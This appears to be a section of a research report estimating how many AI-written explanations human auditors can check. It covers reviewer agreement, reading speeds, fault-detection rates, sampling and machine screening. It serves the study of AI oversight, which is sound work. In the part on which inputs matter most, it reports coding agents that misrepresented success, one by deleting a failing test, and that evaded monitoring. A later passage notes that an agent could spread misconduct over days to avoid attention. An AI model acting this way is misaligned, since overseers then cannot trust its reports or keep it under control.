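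Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa depends on how common flags are. If each auditor had flagged half of the explanations and they had still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) cites a recommended minimum of 0.8 for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Two commercial services that tell advertisers which news articles are "safe" reached only 0.42.

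Trained people also disagree about what counts as hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers labeled each of 540,000 tweets. They agreed only moderately on the boundary between hate and other speech, and agreed most on the more extreme forms of hate. Raw agreement would be a poor measure here because only about 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so two annotators who each flagged that share at random would agree on more than 99% of all tweets.

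People can disagree about how to apply even a written standard. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked Arab annotators to judge 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, with ten people judging each post. The annotators judged that a post broke none of Facebook's written rules about 60% of the time, and said that in their own opinion it needed no moderation 71% of the time. They therefore treated the rules as somewhat stricter than their own views, but applied them far more leniently than Facebook had. Users supplied the posts, so the study doesn't measure how often Facebook is wrong in general.

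Specialists with a narrow question can agree much more closely. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used the same four-level scale to rate the suicide risk in 20 posts. Their weighted kappas, which penalize small disagreements less than large ones, ranged from 0.94 to 0.96, and their ratings never differed by more than one level. Twenty posts are too few to show how closely they would agree on rare or difficult cases.

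Some disagreement comes from different thresholds rather than different understanding. When a new annotator joined the team in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raw agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer labelled 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, while the other two labelled 30.0% and 24.7%. Two people who flag 66.7% and 30.0% of items can agree on at most 63% of them, even if they would rank the items in the same order. Discussing a few borderline examples might fix this, but it would do little for two auditors who flag equally often and choose different items.

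### When the answer key is another reviewer

Low agreement limits how accurate anyone can appear. Suppose that an auditor is right with probability a, that the person rechecking the work is right with probability r, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then

measured accuracy = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

A perfect auditor (a = 1) scores r, so if the rechecker is right 95% of the time, that auditor scores 95% and misses a 98% target like Facebook's. The rechecker's errors can lower the hit rate much more. If the second auditor's verdicts in the table above serve as the answer key, the first auditor's hit rate is 40%, even if the first auditor was right about all 100 explanations.

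Shared mistakes, by contrast, raise the score. An auditor who misses the same deception as the rechecker gets full marks, while one who notices it loses a point. Choosing recheckers for their high scores, as Facebook reportedly did, could entrench shared mistakes, because the people who best matched the previous consensus then judge everyone else. Scores may rise because auditors have learned what their recheckers expect, even though they find no more faults than before.

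A change in reviewers' guidance can also look like a change in the material they review. Meta's estimate of the share of content viewed on Instagram that contained nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to better reviewer training and new workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Similarly, an audit team that revises its definition of "suspicious" halfway through could report a rise in suspicious explanations when the model has not changed.

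Without an agreed definition, reading more explanations mainly produces more disputes. The two auditors above disagree on 12 explanations in 100, so they would disagree on about 120 in 1,000 and be no closer to knowing who was right. Two people can check a claimed test result against the log, but each has to choose their own threshold for calling reasoning "evasive". Some serious faults will fit only a vague label like this, and a team can still ask auditors to flag them. But it should score auditors only on disagreements that the log or a rerun of the model can settle, so that nobody loses points just for being the only one to object.

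## Estimating how many explanations one auditor can review

An auditor's daily capacity depends on how fast they read, how long they can concentrate and how long the explanations are:

items per day = words read per minute × attentive minutes / words per item

The number of faults caught is the result multiplied by the share of faulty items and by the auditor's hit rate. Most of the starting values below are assumptions, which an audit team should replace with its own figures.

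| Input | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reading speed | 238 words a minute | Measured |
| Checking speed | 100 words a minute | Assumed |
| Attentive time | 240 minutes a day | Assumed |
| Length of an item | 500 words | Assumed |
| Share of items with a fault | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed |
| Hit rate | 39.4% | Measured on crowd workers looking for missing steps |
| False alarm rate | 15.5% | Measured on the same crowd workers |
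| Text to audit | 1 billion words a day | Assumed, with a rough check against Anthropic's figures |

### Reading speed and checking speed

The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants. Adults reading English non-fiction silently averaged 238 words a minute, and most fell between 175 and 300. People who read English as a second language are slower, which matters for an international audit team.

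Checking takes longer than reading because the auditor has to look back at earlier steps and compare claims with a log. Some old reading tests come closer to checking because students had to mark a word near the end of a short paragraph that didn't fit. They read about 309 words a minute on text for primary schools. On harder, college-level paragraphs, they averaged 212 on one test, and 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978 on another. Spotting an odd word is easier than checking an argument, so 100 words a minute is a reasonable guess for an auditor, though it may still be too fast for reasoning about code.

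In four attentive hours at these speeds, an auditor can read about 57,000 words or check about 24,000. At 500 words per explanation, that is 114 explanations read or 48 checked. Research on fatigue doesn't establish how many hours an auditor can stay attentive, but four is fairly cautious, since the speech raters in Ling's experiment did best on a six-hour shift divided into three sessions.

An auditor who checks 48 items in four hours has five minutes for each. The security analysts in Moosmann's study had about the same time per case and usually failed to give a valid explanation.

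Reviewing 48 items a day at 5 minutes each leaves no time to write up flags. If an auditor flags 15.5% of items and spends 15 minutes documenting each flag, the average time per item rises to 5 + 0.155 × 15 ≈ 7.3 minutes, and the daily total falls to 33 items.

### How long the explanations are

Five hundred words might suit an agent's final report, but other internal explanations are much shorter or longer.

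| What the auditor checks | Assumed length in words | Items a day at checking speed |
|---|---|---|
| A feature label with ten short examples | 220 | 109 |
| An agent's report | 500 | 48 |
| A reasoning trace | 2,300 | 10 |
| Activation readings for a 500-word passage | 100,000 | 0.24 |

The trace length is based on an average of 156 sentences, from the 13 traces that Chen's group labelled, and an assumed 15 words per sentence. Traces for harder problems could be far longer.

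Labels contain 20 words or fewer, but checking one takes longer than reading it because the auditor also has to see text that activates the feature. Even at 109 labels a day, a person would need roughly five days to check the 540 labels that one pipeline wrote and scored for about $50.

The last row covers the natural language autoencoders described earlier, which write hundreds of tokens about each activation. A 500-word passage, about one page, contains about 670 tokens. If the tool writes 150 words about the activation at each token, the auditor has about 100,000 words of commentary to check, which would take about four days.

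### One engineer's week

Anthropic has published figures on how much its staff would have to read to keep up with their agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that reading everything would take even non-technical employees half their working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's figures by department, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. The table's last two columns are calculated from these figures.

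| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Words | Days for one auditor to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 180,000 | 7.5 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 390,000 | 16 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 645,000 | 27 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 6.4 million | 265 |

One auditor would therefore need more than a working year to check what one engineer's agents write in a week.

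Much of an engineer's output is presumably code, some of which an auditor of explanations could skip. Even if only a tenth of the words were explanation, checking them would take more than five working weeks. According to a summary of the study by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developer forum, the figures cover only interactive sessions, so agents that run without an employee in the conversation would add to the total.

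At 6.4 million words a week, an engineer or researcher's agents produce about 1.3 million per working day. About 790 such employees would account for a billion words a day, and Anthropic has more than 3,500 staff, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A second check suggests that a billion words a day is a reasonable estimate, and perhaps a low one. PyTorchKR's summary (2026) of Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. If that many ran around the clock, each would have to write only 23 words a minute to produce a billion words a day, far slower than people talk.

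### Six auditors and a billion words

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, much the same access as its own employees have, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Evaluators do much more than read logs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, judged how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using evidence that often had several plausible interpretations. But suppose that six auditors, a realistic number for an outside team, did nothing but read.

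| | Checking speed | Plain reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| Words a day, six auditors | 144,000 | 343,000 |
| Share of a billion words | 0.014% | 0.034% |
| Auditors needed to read everything | 41,700 | 17,500 |

Reading everything at checking speed would take about twelve times as many people as Anthropic employs. Even six people reading for eight hours without a pause at 300 words a minute, the top of the usual adult range, would cover less than 0.09% of the total.

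Shorter explanations would not close the gap either. For six auditors to check everything, developers would have to cut each 7,000 words to one.

People inside the company also review few cases. According to PyTorchKR's summary, they reviewed agents' actions about 50 times a week in August. If each review covered 500 words, one auditor could do all 50 in about a day, though reviewing an agent's actions may well involve much more text.

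### From explanations read to faults found

The crowd workers who looked for missing steps in moral arguments provide a rough hit rate for untrained readers. With that rate and one fault in every 1,000 explanations,

faults caught per day = 48 × 0.001 × 0.394 ≈ 0.019

That is one fault every 53 working days. In that time the auditor checks about 2,500 explanations, two or three of them faulty, and raises 394 flags. Only one of the 394 is correct:

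share of flags that are correct = (0.001 × 0.394) / (0.001 × 0.394 + 0.999 × 0.155) ≈ 0.25%

These results are hard to use for judging an individual auditor because the number of catches varies by chance. An auditor who averages one catch every 53 days has a 37% chance of catching nothing in any given 53-day period.

A team might respond to so many false alarms by asking the auditor for stronger evidence before flagging. Suppose that the false alarm rate falls to 2.3% while d′ stays at 0.75. Then

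z(hit rate) = 0.75 + z(2.3%) = 0.75 − 2.00 = −1.25

which is a hit rate of about 11%. The auditor now finds one fault every 195 working days, and one flag in 217 is correct. The auditor raises far fewer flags each day, but finding a fault takes nearly four times as long.

Whether the stricter standard is worthwhile depends on how long someone takes to follow up each flag. With the original standard, finding one fault takes about 212 hours of checking and 394 follow-ups. With the stricter one, it takes 782 hours of checking and 217 follow-ups. The two cost the same if each follow-up takes

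(782 − 212) / (394 − 217) ≈ 3.2 hours

The stricter standard wastes the auditor's time if colleagues can resolve a flag in half an hour, but it saves time overall if each flag requires, say, a day of rerunning the model.

Better judgement could reduce false alarms without lowering the hit rate, which a stricter standard can't do. For half of the flags to be correct at the same hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.04%, which requires a d′ of about 3.1. Among readers of AI reasoning, only Lim's came close to that, and they were checking solutions of about four steps. An audit team is unlikely to reach that d′ with long traces.

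### Which inputs matter most

Each row of the next table changes one starting value, except the two rows on a stricter standard, which lower both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

| Change | Working days per fault caught | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 1 in 394 |
| Plain reading speed, with no loss of accuracy | 22 | 1 in 394 |
| Two attentive hours instead of four | 106 | 1 in 394 |
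| Items of 2,300 words, with the same accuracy | 243 | 1 in 394 |
| Contradictions instead of missing steps (hit rate 69%) | 30 | 1 in 225 |
| Standard as much stricter as that of Evans's radiologists in normal screening | 87 | about 1 in 300 |
| False alarm rate of 2.3%, same d′ | 195 | 1 in 217 |
| One fault per 50 items | 2.6 | 1 in 20 |
| One fault per 10,000 items | 529 | about 1 in 3,900 |

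The share of items that are faulty matters most, because it is the most uncertain input and affects both columns. Reading speed and working hours change how soon the auditor finds something, but not how many flags are correct.

The rate of one fault per 50 comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Severe cases of evading monitoring were about as common. In one example of misrepresented success, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that was failing. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, so an auditor could have caught the false claim by reading the reasoning alongside the report.

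However, a fault rate of 2% per session can mean a much lower rate per 500-word item. If a session runs to 50,000 words and its fault occupies one 500-word passage, only one passage in 5,000 is faulty. An auditor reading separate passages would then find a fault about every 264 working days. The team therefore has to decide what counts as one item before it can use a published rate. A short report covering the whole session may be a better item than a random stretch of its log, provided the auditor can look up the claims.

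Length and reading speed probably affect accuracy as well, although the table treats them separately. An auditor who switches from 100 words a minute to 238 finds more faults only if the hit rate stays above

39.4% × 100 / 238 ≈ 17%

Reading faster could therefore be worthwhile even if accuracy fell a lot. But if the false alarm rate stayed at 15.5%, the auditor would also flag 2.4 times as many sound explanations a day, and someone would have to follow those up. The detection rate could fall below 17% when people click through items quickly, since the paid testers who supervised Claude Code rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

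### When sending more makes review worse

Beyond a certain volume, people can't respond to everything that reaches them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. Anthropic's staff are already short of attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input.

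*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the possibility that each extra item makes a reviewer less reliable on the next. Sending an auditor too many items would then be worse than if the excess only went unread, which would waste effort but do little harm.

Turan labelled 125 commands that an AI agent might run, choosing many difficult cases. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed a person's approval and 31 should have been blocked. Fixed rules and a language model scored each command's risk from 0 to 100. Commands below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous one was

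reliability = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity)]

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review, to 80% at the 35th and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of commands to send | Dangerous commands let through at that share | Dangerous commands let through if the reviewer gets everything |
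|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, sending the reviewer every command lets more dangerous ones through than sending about two-thirds. When some commands skip review, a few dangerous ones run unchecked, but the reviewer sees more of the other dangerous ones while still reliable.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no human reviewers. The curve also largely determines the last column. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer's average error rate over 125 commands is 52%, close to the 57% in the simulation. The difference is probably due to where the dangerous commands fell in the list.

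Real people may follow a very different curve. Mammogram readers lost little or no accuracy over 200 cases, but the Claude Code testers rejected far fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Unlike Turan's reviewer, neither group was perfect at the start. Turan therefore considers the percentages too optimistic and defends only the general pattern that safety rises and then falls as the reviewer's workload grows.

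The best share of commands to send to the reviewer also depends on the automated scorer. Turan's scorer was weak on this set and could catch every dangerous command only by also sending the reviewer nearly every safe one. A better scorer could safely send fewer. Which commands count as dangerous depends on who is judging. Turan's own labels served as the answer key, but three simulated reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). The most pragmatic called 87 of the commands safe, and the most cautious called 45 safe.

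Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to FALCON, a method from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). In learning to defer, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most methods treat the expert's accuracy as fixed. FALCON lets it change with workload, using fatigue curves based on psychology. Turan uses a single straight-line decline in accuracy and compares thresholds. An older method, DeCCaF, keeps each expert's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each can receive.

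FALCON's curves are better supported than Turan's straight line, but a team would still need to check whether they apply to people reading agents' logs. Turan proposes a human study to find out, and believes it would produce the first measured fatigue curve for reviewing agents' actions.

An auditor's capacity may also fall over months. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automation erodes the skills that oversight depends on. Neither the capacity estimate nor Turan's formula includes such a decline, but the possible decline is a reason to measure auditors' accuracy more than once.

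Sending too much can do harm even if auditors never tire. Suppose that an auditor receives 48 explanations a day, 2% of them faulty, and has time to check them all. At a hit rate of 39.4%, the auditor catches about 0.38 faults a day. The team then adds 432 lower-risk explanations, of which 0.1% are faulty. The pile now contains more faults, but the auditor can still check only 48 items. If the auditor picks them at random,

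faults caught per day = 48 × (0.96 + 0.43) / 480 × 0.394 ≈ 0.055

The auditor now catches about a seventh as many faults as before, because they spend most of the day on explanations that are probably sound. If they could still tell which 48 were the riskiest, they would catch as many faults as before, even after receiving the others.

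## Choosing what people read: random samples and machine screening

Auditors can read only a tiny share of what AI systems write, so an audit team has to choose which explanations to review. It can draw them at random, which lets it estimate an upper limit on how common faults are. Or it can use software to pick out suspicious ones, which finds more faults per hour of reading, but then auditors don't see the faults the software misses.

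### What a random sample can prove

Suppose that a share p of all explanations are faulty and that an auditor catches faults at hit rate H. Each randomly chosen item then produces a catch with probability pH, and n items produce none with probability (1 − pH)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest fault rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after the auditor has found nothing:

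upper limit on the fault rate ≈ 3 / (n × H)

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Limit to establish | Items for a perfect reader | Items at a hit rate of 39.4% | Working days for one auditor at that hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 760 | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7,600 | 159 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 76,000 | 1,586 |

The sample size needed hardly depends on how much the AI systems write. Six auditors checking 48 items a day each could read 7,600 in a little over five weeks, and the resulting limit on the share of faulty items would hold whether the sample came from 100,000 explanations or 100 million. But a billion words a day is about two million 500-word items, so a limit of one in 1,000 still allows up to 2,000 faulty items a day.

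"Found nothing" has to mean that investigation confirmed none of the auditor's flags, because an auditor with the crowd workers' false alarm rate would flag about 1,180 of 7,600 sound items. If investigation confirms one fault, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. The hit rate, H, also has to count faults that leave no sign in the text as misses. If half of all faults are of this kind, H halves and the sample has to double.

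The items must also be independent. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for deciding whether a company can rely on an AI agent, and they don't count repeated runs of one task as separate cases. By the same logic, 3,000 passages from 100 agent sessions provide much less evidence than 3,000 passages from 3,000 sessions. Chatrath and colleagues also advise using the lower end of the confidence interval when reviewers' success rate is an estimate, which would make the samples in the table larger.

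### Sampling by stakes

Random sampling fails when a single fault could be catastrophic. If a million explanations contain one such fault, a sample of 7,600 has a 0.76% chance of including it, and the auditor has about a 0.3% chance of catching it. Even an auditor who read every explanation would have only a 39.4% chance of catching it.

Financial auditors face a similar problem when one wrong invoice could matter more than thousands of others. They commonly examine every item above a certain size and sample the rest in proportion to value. In monetary unit sampling, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $50,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be picked as a $500 one. The limit then applies to money instead of invoices. If an auditor who never misses an error checks the invoices behind 300 dollars sampled from accounts worth $10 million and finds none overstated, they can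 be 95% confident that overstatements total no more than about 1%, or $100,000.

An audit team could treat agents' actions in the same way. Suppose it has time to read 2,400 explanations, and 400 of the million concern actions that could do severe harm, such as deleting customer data or switching off monitoring. Reading all 400 takes one auditor just over eight days and raises the chance of catching a single fault among them from 0.09% to 39.4%. The team can then draw the other 2,000 at random. With this smaller random sample, the upper limit it can put on the overall fault rate rises only from 0.32% to 0.38%.

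Explanations have no dollar value, however, so someone has to assign the stakes. Monetary unit sampling is known to be poor at finding understated amounts, because an invoice recorded at $5 instead of $50,000 will almost never be selected. Similarly, an agent's report that leaves out a deletion can look low-stakes and is then unlikely to be selected. The team should therefore base the stakes on the agent's permissions and log, not on its own account.

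### Letting software choose

Software that screens for suspicious explanations can give auditors a set with a much higher share of faulty ones. If 1,000 of a million explanations are faulty, and the screen catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, about 8% of the flagged explanations will be faulty, compared with 0.1% of the full million.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
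| Screen flags the item | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Screen passes the item | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Of the items the machine flags, 8.3% are faulty, compared with 0.1% of the original million. Auditors with a hit rate of 39.4% would catch about 355 faults by reading all the flagged items, but only about four by reading the same number of items picked at random. Nearly one in five of the items the auditors themselves flag would be faulty, compared with one in 394 under random sampling.

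These gains depend on an excellent screen, with a d′ of about 3.6. Park's AI judge had a best hit rate of 79% on omissions, at a false alarm rate of 20%. At those rates, it would send human reviewers about 200,000 of the million items, and only 0.4% of those would be faulty.

The excellent screen would flag about 21,800 of two million items a day, but six auditors can check only 288. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, even a perfect screen would flag 2,000 a day, about seven times what the team can read. The team would have to rank the flagged items and start at the top.

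Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 270 reviews of code changes cost $23.30 with Anthropic's Opus model and $1.23 with its smaller Haiku model. At those prices, a million reviews would cost about $86,000 with Opus or $4,600 with Haiku, while one auditor would need more than 20,000 working days to do the same number.

### Why auditors must read some of what the screen passes

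The screen in the example also misses 100 faults, which no one will find without reading items it didn't flag. If a team reads only flagged items, every fault it confirms is one the screen caught, so the screen appears to catch 100% of faults, whatever its real hit rate is. The team can correct this estimate only by reading unflagged items too.

A random sample of 7,600 unflagged items, though, can reveal that the screen has collapsed but can't measure a gradual decline. If the screen had failed completely and let all 1,000 faults through, auditors reading the sample would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the screen caught 70% of faults instead of 90%, they would still have about a 40% chance of finding none. If it caught 90%, they would have to read about 75,000 items to expect to find three faults.

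The faults left in the unflagged pile may also be harder for people to spot. If auditors caught only 10% of them, finding none in 7,600 items would establish an upper limit of about one fault in 250 items, not one in 1,000.

Some of a screen's misses are easier to prevent. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked up a line that exposed the error, so requiring those lookups would have prevented its misses. Requiring lookups works only where the evidence is available.

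### Breast screening in Sweden

The best field evidence for machine screening comes from a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared standard reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each woman's mammograms and helped them find suspicious areas.

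| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The higher hit rate is statistically significant, but the fall in cancers between screenings is not. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in reading, which fits the design. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of examinations went to one reader. The rest went to two, so the average was about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a 45% reduction.

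The trial shows that a machine can redirect human attention without harming accuracy, and may improve it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one reader read each low-risk or intermediate-risk examination and two read each high-risk one. Because a radiologist still read every examination, the trial does not show that people can safely skip those the machine rates as low risk. It also can't separate the effect of assigning readers by risk from the effect of the AI's help with finding cancers.

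Research on letting some examinations go unread by people has been far more cautious than an audit would have to be. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an earlier study in which software set aside the lowest-risk examinations. This reduced the reading by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. The screen in the worked example sets aside almost 99% of the explanations and misses 10% of the faults.

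The Swedish researchers could also count missed cancers because these tend to show up within a couple of years, whereas deceptive traces that get past a screen seldom show up later.

### Ranking security alerts by risk

A ranking suits a team with a fixed amount of time, because its members can start at the top and stop when the time runs out. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five simple signs that a security alert might be real:

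- The rule that raised it has a high severity level.
- Many alerts hit the same machine within about a minute.
- Several different kinds of alert hit the same machine within about an hour.
- The kind of alert is rare.
- The alerts do not recur at regular intervals.

They combined the five into one score and tested it on eight sets of alerts, setting the weights for each set from the other seven. On average, a randomly chosen real alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone and 50% for chance. The variety of alerts was the best single sign. Rarity and irregularity alone did not do significantly better than chance, although an auditor might well expect unusual alerts to be the suspicious ones.

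The set with the smallest share of real alerts had 44 among 9,186. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of them, whereas a ranking by severity would have put about 29 there. Even so, only about one in every 21 alerts in that top tenth was real.

The test conditions were more favourable than those in most security work. Only one set came from a real company's network, and the attack in it was simulated. Real alerts made up at least 0.5% of every set, whereas only about 0.01% of the alerts at the Illinois supercomputing centre came from successful attacks. Uetz and colleagues measured the order of the queue but did not test how analysts would use it. An attacker could also lower the score by spacing out the steps of an attack, and an agent could similarly avoid attention by spreading misconduct over several days.

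Audits could still use this idea by ranking agents' sessions by how many different kinds of warning each one raises, instead of treating every warning separately. To judge such a ranking, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, recommend fixing the acceptable share of missed attacks first and then measuring how much the queue shrinks. A team that fixed the size of the queue first might never learn what share of attacks it was missing. They also recommend testing on alerts newer than the ones used to build the system.

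### How much review an agent needs

Another option is to let the agent's own stated confidence decide which of its answers people check. Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is then

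reliability = share accepted × agent's accuracy on those + share reviewed × reviewers' success

The READY framework finds the threshold that meets a reliability target with the least human review, then tests it on cases that weren't used to choose it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference that an ordinary accuracy ranking would not show.

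The formula also shows what review adds:

gain in reliability = share reviewed × (reviewers' success − agent's accuracy on the reviewed cases)

Chatrath and colleagues set thresholds to reach 81%, five points above the target, assuming that reviewers succeed 90% of the time. If each threshold only just reached 81%, Sonnet 5 was right in about 61% of the cases it sent for review and GPT-5.4 in about 69%. GPT-5.4's low confidence therefore barely indicated error, and reviewers of either model would have spent most of their time on correct answers.

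No clinicians took part, so the 90% figure is untested. If reviewers succeeded only 61% of the time, reviewing Sonnet 5's doubtful cases would achieve nothing. READY therefore reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system still qualifies, which an audit team could compare with its own reviewers' rate. It also allows a separate limit on severe failures, because the basic measure counts trivial and dangerous mistakes equally.

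*The Checking Problem* (2026) estimated how much output people must review when regulated firms use AI tools. If a tool gave no sign of its confidence, all its output needed review. Requiring it to cite sources and state its confidence cut that to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work cut review only slightly further, to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and pushed errors over the limit. According to the paper, estimates made when the right answers are already known understate the amount of review needed about 2.7-fold.

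### Blind spots that models and people share

A second screen helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Two screens that each miss 30% of faults will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the text is closer to the second case, because they share training data and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so this problem could grow.

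Experiments with planted errors suggest that the overlap is still only partial.

- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions.
- In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best model caught 71.6% of the errors and all the models together caught 83.3%.
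- In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), even the combined reviews of two models matched only 56.7% of the errors.

Combining screens also increases the number of false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If five screens each wrongly and independently flagged 1% of sound items, together they would flag about 49,000 of the 999,000 sound items in the worked example. Even if they caught 93% of the faults, fewer than 2% of the flagged items would be faulty.

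People, too, can miss the faults a model misses. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), breast lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. The paper proposes giving both the same cases and counting how often they fail together. An audit team could test its auditors and screening model this way, using explanations whose faults it already knows. Separate hit rates for the two would not show how often both miss the same fault.

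### Screens that reject sound work

Elaborate explanations can make an AI screen too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation, from no account to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement in question.

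| Account shown to the screening model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.12 |
| Detailed steps | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.59 |
| Detailed steps with a claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.58 |

The long accounts shifted the models' criterion so that they rejected more sound work, but didn't cause them to miss errors. A screen like this would send auditors about 50% more sound items and almost the same number of faults. Confident wording had roughly the opposite effect on crowd workers, who flagged less.

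The effect occurred mainly in three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next rejected 58% of correct recommendations when given no account and 96% when given the longest one. The increase was much smaller in two Claude Opus models. Qwen3-Next was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so a team couldn't have used its confidence to filter out the false alarms.

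Some of the false alarms arose because customer reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described. Adding the labels was easy and cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points. An audit team could likewise link every piece of evidence to the claim it concerns, or remove the agent's account before screening the work. It should also test the screen on long explanations it knows are sound. But all the errors in this experiment were in plain view, so it can't show whether a polished account would hide subtler ones.

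### Summaries that nobody has checked

A team could also have a model summarize each explanation and give auditors the summary. Condensing a 2,300-word trace to 200 words would let them cover more than 11 times as many. But the summary is another internal explanation, and nobody has checked it either. The auditor can catch only faults that survive the summarizing:

overall hit rate = share of faults that survive × hit rate on the summary

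If half of the faults appear in the summaries and auditors catch 60% of those, the overall hit rate is 30%. That is below 39.4%, but auditors would still catch more faults per day because they would cover many more traces. Summaries could therefore be useful for finding common faults. They are a poor basis for clearing a single high-stakes session, where the faults they omit matter more than the number of traces covered.

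A second model may not catch what a summary leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy for omissions that AI judges miss in machine-written clinical notes. Each changed how readily the judges flagged omissions, but none made them usefully better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones. The paper cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of plain errors. A team that relies on summaries should therefore have people compare a random sample of them with the originals.

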